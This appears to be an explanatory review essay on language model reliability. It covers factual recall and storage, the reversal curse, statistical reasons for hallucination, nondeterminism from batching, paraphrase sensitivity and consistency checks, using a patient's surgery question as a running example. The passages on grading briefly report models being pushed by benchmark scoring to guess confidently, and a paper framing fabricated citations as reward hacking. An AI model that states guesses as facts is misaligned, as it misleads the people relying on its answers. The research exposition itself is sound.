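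Newer models were not significantly more accurate on factual questions than older models of the same size. Among 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. That interval allows for slow progress of up to 4 points a year, but not for the gains of about 2 points a month that models of a fixed size made on GPQA Diamond, a reasoning test of hard science questions. Li explains the difference by arguing that better training can compress a skill into fewer parameters, whereas a fact such as the founding year of a museum can't be derived from other knowledge.

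Models also recall more about entities that text mentions often, but each fact about an entity needs its own mentions. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the right name 73% of the time and the right founding or opening year 47% of the time. For entities with five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Text about a famous bridge often repeats its name but rarely gives its opening year. Similarly, a model may have a lot of information about the patient's hospital but none about its complication rate. Models also often guessed at years, giving wrong ones in 37 to 47% of cases, compared with under 1% when asked for capital cities.

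Li gives no credit for abstaining, so a model can score lower because it has become more cautious. Without reasoning, Claude Opus scored 73.5% in version 4.6 and 61.9% in version 4.8, a drop Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

A model that answers one of Li's questions wrongly may lack the fact, or it may know the fact but fail to produce it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test called WikiProfile to tell these cases apart. The test covers 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and they ran it on 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families.

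One example they use is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They test whether a model has encoded such a fact by giving it the original passage, typically about 100 words long, cut off just before the answer. In one version the model continues the text, and in another it answers a question placed at the end. They turn reasoning off so that the model cannot work out the answer. They test whether the model knows the fact by asking four questions without the passage. Two direct questions follow the order of the source ("Where did Oasis play its first gig?"), and two reverse questions invert it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?").

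The model answers each question eight times. Its grade g for a question is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones. The definitions are then:

encoded: g > 0.5 on at least one of the two passage tasks

known: g > 0.5 on all four questions

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 25 to 33% without reasoning, or 11 to 12% with it. Larger models mostly improved on storage. The share of facts with no sign of storage fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion), while recall failures became more common.

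Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because a fact needs one success out of two to count as encoded and four out of four to count as known. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would appear to encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, although it handles both kinds of task equally well. Real answers about one fact are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but I would not take the 25 to 33% as a clean measure of lost access. A safer comparison uses direct questions alone. On these, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded, so removing the passage made about a sixth of them unavailable.

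Recall was worst for facts from rarely visited pages, often called long-tail facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. It recalled 85% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages but only 63% of those from the least visited. For Wikipedia facts and models of this size, failure to encode rare facts explains only a small part of the errors on them, though researchers had usually given it as the cause.

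In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and only 5 to 20% of those they had not encoded. This is surprising because none of the questions needs several steps of logic. Answers became more consistent with reasoning on, which is evidence against the explanation that reasoning helps by varying the answers and so giving the right one more chances to appear. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the intermediate text helps the model retrieve facts it already stores, as a person may find a name on the tip of the tongue by thinking about related things.

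### The reversal curse

Reverse questions are harder because of how models are trained. When a model reads that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, training makes "Boardwalk" more probable after the words about Oasis. Nothing in that step makes "Oasis" more probable after words about the Boardwalk. A model that has learned a fact in one order may therefore fail to produce it in the other, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. This failure counts as an error only if the reverse statement follows from the original, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names does not guarantee this. For example, a model that has learned that every surgeon is a doctor is right not to call every doctor a surgeon.

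On WikiProfile, GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts when asked direct questions and 74% when asked reverse ones. Reasoning reduced this 9-point gap to 2 points. When Calderon and colleagues provided four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. They infer that the models encode the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

That inference seems too strong to me. If "Oasis" is among the options, a model can check whether Oasis fits with "first gig at the Boardwalk", which uses the link in its original direction. Reasoning could do the same by proposing bands and testing each. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) give another reason for doubt in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They found that training methods that cure the reversal curse work only if they make the model predict the first name as well as the second. Inside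 the model, the two directions looked like separate entries rather than one fact that it could read either way.

Both accounts have the same practical consequence. Suppose a hospital's website states that Dr Osei leads its hernia unit. If one patient asks the model what Dr Osei does and another asks who leads the hernia unit, the second is more likely to get a wrong name, because that question reverses the order of the text. Turning on reasoning or including a list of the hospital's surgeons in the prompt would help the second patient.

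### Well-documented and barely documented facts

Li attributes gaps in knowledge to limited storage, while Calderon and colleagues find that the best models store nearly all the facts in their test, WikiProfile. Much of this difference comes from which facts they tested. WikiProfile uses Wikipedia articles, and other websites copy and paraphrase even the least visited of these. Li's hardest questions include some about computer scientists whose papers have only 10 to 50 citations. The leading models scored 22 to 28% on this hardest tier, and Li attributes some of that to lucky guesses.

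The studies also count failures differently. Li asks one bare question, so a fact that the model stores but cannot produce counts as missing. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning gives some idea of how many such facts there are. In 30 of these comparisons, Li found that reasoning raised scores by an average of only 2.3 points, with the largest gains in the third and fourth tiers and none in the seventh. This pattern would make sense if the models had stored many of the facts they missed in the middle tiers but almost none of those they missed in the seventh. One exception was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rose from 16.5% to 46.4% on the sixth tier with reasoning on, so it had stored many facts that a test without reasoning would have counted as missing.

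Limited capacity alone does not explain why models fail to store facts. At 2 bits per parameter, the largest Gemma 3 could hold 54 billion bits, nearly four times what Allen-Zhu and Li estimated Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Yet it showed no sign of storing 23% of the Wikipedia facts, probably because they appeared too rarely in its training data, among too much other text. A larger model or more reasoning may therefore help the patient with a standard fact about her operation, but probably not with a figure that appears only in her hospital's annual report. She would do better to give the model that report.

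### Why pretraining produces false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace guesses at missing facts first to pretraining. They prove that a base model, meaning one that has not yet been fine-tuned, will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their proof compares the task of writing true statements with the simpler task of recognising them.

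Let E be the set of plausible but false texts, and |E| the number of texts in it. Imagine a quiz in which each item must be labeled valid or invalid. Half the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the language, and half are errors picked at random from E. We can use any base model to answer the quiz by labeling a text "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.

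Mistakes in the quiz imply mistakes in writing. If the model labels an error valid, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. If it labels valid texts invalid, it gives each of them a probability of 1/|E| or less, so together they can take up at most |V|/|E|. A well-calibrated model, however, gives the whole region below the threshold about as much probability as the real language does. Whatever the valid texts there do not take up must go to errors. Putting the two cases together gives

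error rate ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability of texts above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the real language. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if the two totals differed, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and the reply "I don't know" is excluded, one possible answer is right and 364 are wrong. The model has no basis for choosing, so it gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, and therefore labels all 365 dates invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, but that date makes up half the quiz, so its quiz error rate is 50%. With δ at zero, the formula then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, for the model's own answers. A model that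 picks a date at random is indeed wrong 99.7% of the time.

How often a model will face such gaps depends on how many facts its training text leaves out. Alan Turing found that the share of observations that have occurred exactly once is roughly the chance that the next one will be new. Suppose a text contains ten statements of birthdays, four about Albert Einstein, four about Marie Curie, one about a town councillor and one about a retired nurse. Two of the ten concern people who appear once, so about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people who are not in the text. A base model that imitates the text will give dates for such people about that often, and nearly all of these dates will be wrong. Its hallucination rate on birthdays (the share of all its answers that are false) should therefore be at least about 20%. The single mentions are used to estimate how much the text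 leaves out, and the model may still give the councillor's birthday correctly because it was in the training text.

Ten statements are too few for a guarantee. With N training statements, a share s that occur once and |E| wrong answers per question, Kalai and colleagues prove that with 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For 100 million birthday statements and a share of 20%, this comes to 18%, minus any miscalibration. For a million statements, it is about 8%.

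### Why grading rewards a guess

Fine-tuning teaches the model to abstain in these cases to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give credit only for right answers, so a wrong guess scores the same as an abstention, and any chance of being right makes guessing the better choice. Developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so they favour models that guess.

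Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added an experiment in a later version of the argument, published in *Nature*. They gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who went by accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer and the grading applied it, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried.

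The experiment shows which method a scoreboard would favour, but not how much of the guessing in released models comes from optimising for such scores. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly objects that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes without separating them by experiment. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence that rewards matter. Models received partial credit in reinforcement learning for replying "I don't know", and moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This makes the incentive argument more plausible, though a change in rewards could reduce guessing even if rewards had not caused it.

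### Assumptions and replies

The proof about rare facts assumes that each question has one right answer, picked at random from many and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Birthdays roughly fit this assumption, but complication rates do not, because different hospitals tend to have similar rates for the same operation, and a guess based on the national average may be nearly right. The proof also assumes error-free training text, but this makes the bound conservative, since real text contains falsehoods that a model can also learn.

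Kalai and Vempala (2024), who introduced the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that many facts may appear only once even in a text the size of the web, because developers remove duplicates and unremarkable facts in sources such as the minutes of public meetings may appear nowhere else. They add that there is no statistical reason why pretraining should produce errors about facts that appear many times. References to published articles are facts of this kind, as most appear in several indexes and on their authors' web pages, yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a possible cause. The results from WikiProfile point to another, that a model may store a reference and fail to recall it.

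Despite that paper's title, its authors deny that hallucination is inevitable. The bound applies to calibrated base models, and a system can avoid it by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, but it fails as a model of language because it does not make statements as often as people do. Other theories start from different assumptions and reach different limits. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on a theory in which an algorithm that keeps seeing new valid examples can, for a broad class of languages, stop making errors after a finite time.

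Released models differ widely in how often they abstain, as the hallucination rates of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 show. Both were pretrained, so the statistics of pretraining do not force a finished model to guess as often as Fable 5.2 does.

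## Asking the same question again, and in other words

The patient doesn't know the correct answer for her own case, but she can ask the model twice and compare the replies. If she sends exactly the same prompt again, any difference, called run-to-run variation, must come from the random choice of tokens or from the computers that run the model. If she rewords the question but keeps its meaning, the new wording may also change the reply, an effect called wording sensitivity. Researchers need both tests because they can't tell how much a new wording matters until they know how much replies differ when the prompt stays the same.

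### Repeating an identical prompt

Sampling is the obvious reason replies differ. If the model has a credence of two thirds that she should have the operation, two clear replies will agree about 56% of the time, and five will all agree about 14% of the time. A few matching replies are therefore weak evidence that the model's credence is close to one.

Greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) removes that random choice, but the same prompt often still gets different replies, partly because of rounding. Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds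 to 1,010. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for language models, keeps fewer than three significant decimal digits.

Rounding alone would not make answers vary if the computer always added numbers in the same order. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the changes in order to the varying timing of the many calculations that a graphics processor (GPU) runs in parallel. The AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation in its post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) and argues that it misses the main cause. The lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results matched to the last bit. According to the lab, a server that receives exactly the same set of requests will also produce exactly the same outputs.

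A busy service, however, saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies. When the batch is large, each processor core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the program splits long sums among several cores and combines the partial results. That changes the order of addition and hence the rounding. The reply the patient receives can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. A calculation is called batch-invariant if it gives the same result for a request whatever the size of the batch.

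The rounding differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run but trailed it by 46.64% to 46.65% in another. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word in each run, and the rest of each output was built on different text.

To see how often this happens, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, at a temperature of zero. It got 80 distinct replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city, so the 80 distinct texts may not be 80 different accounts of his life. When the lab switched to batch-invariant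 calculations, all 1,000 replies were identical, but these calculations were slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two batch-invariant versions, neither of which the lab had optimised much.

Yuan and colleagues measured whether such differences affect correctness. They ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers directly, varied by only 1.7 points on AIME. Reasoning models write much longer texts, so rounding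 is more likely to change a token somewhere, and their top two tokens are often nearly tied. Doing the calculations with 32-bit numbers removed almost all of the variation.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues that found larger swings, with accuracy moving by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. The same paper argues against making models deterministic, and the patient's case gives one reason to hesitate. If "Yes" leads "No" by 50.1% to 49.9%, a deterministic service will tell her yes every time, so asking again won't show her how close the decision was.

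### When repeated answers agree

Recent studies of run-to-run variation have reached very different results, partly because they set different tasks. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, studied an open-ended one. They gave eight models the same 100 customer-support records and asked, for example, for the top three complaints, repeating each of three questions ten times at the providers' default settings. For each pair of runs they matched the themes that meant the same and calculated

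theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Here K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in the two lists, and M is the number that match. Two lists of five themes with two in common have a churn of 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable model, with an average churn of 0.62, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. At these rates, a manager who ran the same report twice would see most of the list change.

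These figures depend heavily on how the program matched themes. It compared their names and accepted a match only above a set level of similarity, so "slow refunds" and "delays in returning money" might count as different complaints. In a second set of runs with Fable 5, churn was 0.55 at the researchers' chosen level, 0.36 at the loosest level they tried and 0.81 at the strictest. Even 0.36 is high for a report meant to guide a company's priorities. Much of the instability seems to come from letting the model draw up new categories each time. On 1,000 records, Claude Opus 4.8 had a churn of 0.77 when it sorted the records afresh and 0.10 when it worked from a stored classification.

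*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 practice questions for a certificate in Scrum, a method for organising software teams. Each model answered the questions five times with each of three kinds of prompt. Accuracy was between about 90% and 97%, and its standard deviation across runs was only 0.1 to 0.58 percentage points.

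A steady score does not prove that the individual answers were steady, because a question that goes from right to wrong can cancel out one that goes from wrong to right. Some simple probability shows how many such flips a steady score can hide. If a model has probability p of answering a question correctly on any run, that question adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of correct answers. Two runs disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p), since either run may be the correct one. Adding up over all the questions, and assuming that they vary independently,

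expected disagreements between two runs = 2 × variance of the number correct

Vilar and colleagues found the largest standard deviation for GPT-5 mini, at 0.58 points, or 5.8 questions. That gives a variance of about 33.5, so two runs would be expected to disagree on about 67 questions, nearly 7% of the test. The smallest, for Gemini 3 Flash, was 0.1 points, or one question, which implies about two disagreements. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the variance, so the real figures could be well above or below these. Still, although both models' scores look stable, GPT-5 mini may change about thirty times as many answers between runs as Gemini 3 Flash.

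In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding to run three models twice on 6,596 versions of 902 school mathematics problems, testing one model both with and without its reasoning mode. Between the two runs, 1.2% to 2.3% of the results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. About as many changed in each direction, so accuracy hardly changed.

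Models can also give the same wrong answer consistently. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to predict how 340 people had answered survey questions about vaccines, given each person's age, sex, education, income, religion and political party. They repeated every request ten times at a low temperature and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or more on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% of the respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4% did.

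### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

A paraphrase test requires paraphrases that keep the meaning of the original question. If the patient first asks whether she should have the operation and then whether she should have it this month, a different reply is not a failure. In their October 2026 study of what they call accessibility, Faghih and colleagues therefore put each paraphrase through several checks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the candidates, and a program discarded any that shared more than 80% of their words with the original. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini then judged whether each remaining candidate asked for the same thing. A smaller program also had to find that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators checked 1,072 pairs and agreed with the automatic decision on 97 to 98% of them.

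The researchers took questions from six benchmarks:

- SimpleQA, which asks for short, obscure facts
- TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions
- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems
- MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems
- MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects
- BFCL, which asks a model to call software functions correctly

They kept the questions that had at least five valid wordings, and the typical question had seven to ten, including the original. They ran each test on 18 to 21 models, with greedy decoding and any reasoning mode turned off. The models ranged from Phi-1.5 and GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4-mini, so the results do not cover the leading models of late 2026.

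The accessibility of a question is the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. A question is "reliable" if its accessibility is 1, "absent" if it is 0, and "brittle" if it is anything in between, because whether the model gets it right then depends on the wording. The table gives the median across models for each benchmark. Each column's median is calculated separately, so subtracting one column from another does not give an exact result.

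| Benchmark | Right in the original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 3% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6% |
| TruthfulQA | 49% | 18.5% | 77% | 55% |
| GSM8K | 94% | 78% | 98% | 20% |
| MATH-500 | 84% | 69% | 93% | 24% |
| MMLU | 71% | 46% | 87% | 37% |
| BFCL | 74% | 58% | 84% | 23.5% |

SimpleQA has few brittle questions only because most models could not answer its questions in any wording. On TruthfulQA, the median model answered about half of the questions correctly as published, but fewer than a fifth correctly in every wording. When it got a published question right, it failed at least one paraphrase 65% of the time. For about 15% of the questions, most of the other wordings gave a different result from the original.

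"Brittle" covers a wide range, however, since a single failure is enough. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each wording correctly would fail at least once over nine wordings on 61% of questions, although any one answer would probably be right. Faulty paraphrases also add to the total. If 2% of them changed the meaning, about 15% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one faulty paraphrase, though it would not always change the result. On a four-option test such as MMLU, a model that picked at random for each of seven wordings would look brittle on 87% of questions. Some of the 37% is therefore guesswork that produces different answers to different wordings, and a correct answer to one wording does not show that the model has the knowledge.

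Testing more wordings would raise the brittle shares, because a new wording can turn a reliable or absent question into a brittle one but never the reverse. They are therefore best read as the share of questions for which the researchers found some wording that mattered, not as the chance that a user will get a different answer.

### Separating wording from chance

Some of these changes might have happened without any rewording. To check, Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B about 400 questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. Each question had seven wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers could then compare pairs of answers to the same wording with pairs of answers to different wordings, using the same sampling settings for both.

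Answers to different wordings of a question disagreed more often than answers to the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen3-8B gave one right and one wrong answer in 6.6% of pairs with the same wording and 17.2% of pairs with different wordings. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleQA, where it answered only about 1% of questions correctly, so few pairs could contain one right and one wrong answer. With greedy decoding, answers to the same wording disagreed in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases, and answers to different wordings in up to 16.4%.

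Chance still affects the brittle shares. When the researchers repeated the GSM8K test with greedy decoding and the same wordings, measured accessibility changed for 5.5 to 11.6% of questions, depending on the model. This is not negligible next to the median brittle share of 20% on that benchmark.

Reasoning did not remove sensitivity to wording, and on one benchmark it increased it. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning off and on. The average share of questions answered correctly in every wording rose from 14% to 24% on TruthfulQA and from 71% to 78% on GSM8K. On MMLU it fell from 52% to 41%, although accuracy fell by only 3 points.

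### One success or five

The patient would like to know how often the model would be right however she asked. A programmer who can test each reply may care only whether one of several attempts works. Faghih and colleagues define a measure for each of them. If A is the accessibility of a question and someone tries k wordings picked at random, then

Access@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − A)^k

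Reliable@k = average over questions of A^k

Access@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and (1 − A)^k is the probability that they all fail. Reliable@k is the probability that all k succeed. With one attempt, Access@k and Reliable@k both equal the average accessibility.

Suppose one model always answers half of the questions correctly, whatever the wording, and always fails on the rest. A second model can answer every question, but only in half of the wordings. If a question is asked in five wordings, the second model has about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of answering correctly every time and about a 97% chance of answering correctly at least once.

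| Model | One attempt | Access@5 | Reliable@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on half of the questions | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Right half of the time on every question | 50% | 97% | 3% |

The two models would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. The second is far better for the programmer, who can run each reply and keep the one that works. The patient can't test replies this way, so the first model is safer for her, but only if she can tell which half of the questions it can answer, and she can't learn that from Reliable@5 alone.

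Real models show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. On BFCL, GPT-5.4-mini and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had nearly the same average accessibility, but GPT-5.4-mini was 9.6 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 6.8 points behind on Access@5. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose averages were within 2 points of each other. In 53% of the pairs, one model scored higher on Reliable@5 and the other on Access@5.

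That proportion is less striking than it looks, because arithmetic makes disagreement common among near-ties. With two attempts, Access@2 and Reliable@2 always add up to twice the average, so if two models have exactly the same average, whichever is ahead on one measure must be behind on the other. Both gaps were larger than 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs.

Asking a question once in each of five wordings, instead of five times in the same wording, raised Access@5 by 1 to 10 points and lowered Reliable@5 by up to 11. A developer who tests a medical chatbot by sending each prompt five times will therefore tend to overestimate how dependable it is for patients, who all phrase their questions differently. Testing with several wordings need not require more model calls. On the four benchmarks with 600 or more questions, asking half the questions in two wordings each took as many calls as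 an ordinary run and usually estimated Access@2 and Reliable@2 to within 5 points.

Nobody knows how closely the test wordings resemble what real people type. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them all in fluent English, in styles such as formal, casual or polite. A patient may misspell the name of her operation or put two questions into one sentence. Such prompts could produce more disagreement than the polished paraphrases, but the study does not measure this.

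### Formatting and the scoring objection

Small changes to a prompt's layout, even to its punctuation, can change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts that included worked examples. One prompt might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", while another might put the labels in capitals, replace the colon with a dash or start a new line. For each of 53 tasks, they measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts they found. Across the Llama 2 and Falcon models, the median difference was 7.5 points, even with only ten layouts per task, and the difference on one task with Llama-2-13B reached 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

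The layout could change which model scored higher. When Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B differed by at least 2 points with one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would reverse the order by at least as much. Those models are now several generations old. Sclar and colleagues' scoring has also been criticized because it did not judge what a reply meant. One of their two methods checked which permitted answer the model gave the highest probability, and the other checked whether the reply began with exactly the expected words.

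Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. If the expected answer is "B" and the model writes out the text of option B instead, a strict program marks it wrong. A template that changes the style of the model's answers can then make the model seem to know much less. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and scored the replies both by the usual rules and with a second model that judged their meaning.

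On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the usual scoring rules, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the meaning of the answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Rankings of the four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between them rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is strong evidence that earlier studies overstated how much templates affect average scores, and a good reason to treat the 76-point figure with caution.

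The same paper contains evidence against a broader reading of the objection. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, which removes any error that a rigid grading program might add. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which the researchers take as a sign that templates have little effect. On the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the model was right. That share was 48% on the hard science questions of GPQA Diamond, and 14% even for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where the average had become so steady.

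Studies that rephrase the question itself and grade answers by meaning have found similar results. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), done by the same group some months before the accessibility study, tested 13 models on verified paraphrases. It graded open-ended factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and in mathematics it treated different ways of writing a number as the same answer. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points between the original wordings and the paraphrases. The study also compared the grade for each original question with the most common grade across its wordings. For GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, accuracy was 38.3% using the original grades and 38.4% using the most common grades, but the two grades differed on 14% of the questions. For the small Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, accuracy was the same either way, but the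 grades differed on 23% of the questions.

Because there were three grades, some of these changes must have been between a wrong answer and an abstention. Such changes do not affect accuracy, but they matter a good deal to someone who might act on the wrong answer. Together, the studies support Hua and colleagues about average scores for current models. They do not support the idea that individual answers stay the same when a question is reworded, which matters because the patient is relying on an individual answer.

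Rigid scoring still affects results. *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (Singh and Vempati, 2026) tested whether models could write commands for particle physics software. In an audit of 85 replies from 17 deployed models, only two passed the strict scoring program. Another nine passed once the researchers removed visible reasoning and the Markdown marks that many models put around code. The other 74 still failed because their physics content was wrong or missing. Strict scoring therefore rejected most of the good replies but caused few of the failures. The strictness was partly justified, because physics software may reject a command with stray marks around it, whereas a patient reading a reply can ignore them.

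## Checking whether separate answers and preferences fit together

A model can answer a question the same way however it is worded and still contradict its answer to a related question. For example, it might give the patient a 90% chance of success and a 25% chance of failure. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true figure.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test for models that outperform people and whose answers nobody is qualified to mark. One model they tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. Rotating or mirroring a position changed Leela's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%, although the positions were equivalent. Errors of that size were rare, but a novice could recognise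 them.

### Rules for probabilities

Three rules cover most of the checks that researchers run on stated probabilities.

| Rule | What must hold | Replies that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 90% for success, 25% for failure |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is no higher than P(A) or P(B) | 70% for success, 80% for success and a return to work within a month |
| Conditional probability | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 80% for success, 50% for a return to work if it succeeds, 60% for both (it should be 40%) |

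People often break the conjunction rule by judging a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. Zhou and colleagues included items on this error in their rationality benchmark but adapted them from published psychology studies, so the puzzles and their solutions may be in a model's training text. A consistency check can instead use new questions on any subject.

### A sure loss

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti explained what is wrong with incoherent probabilities by treating them as prices. Suppose a ticket pays 1.00 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event has a probability of 0.60 should be willing to pay 0.60 for the ticket. If they would also pay 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1.00 if the event doesn't happen, they will pay 1.10 for the pair. Exactly one of the tickets will pay out, so they lose 0.10 whatever happens. If their two prices added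 up to 0.90, someone could buy both tickets from them and make a guaranteed profit.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. De Finetti proved that a finite set of probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

Incoherence reduces accuracy even when nobody bets on the probabilities. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Probabilities of 0.60 that an event will happen and 0.50 that it won't score 0.205 if it happens and 0.305 if it doesn't. Subtracting 0.05 from each makes them add up to 1 and lowers the score to 0.2025 or 0.3025, an improvement of only 0.0025 in either case.

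### Early tests on forecasts

Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 about future events. The probabilities the models gave for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points in 53% of pairs for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 11% for GPT-4. The models also failed checks of Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, in 69% and 59% of cases, respectively.

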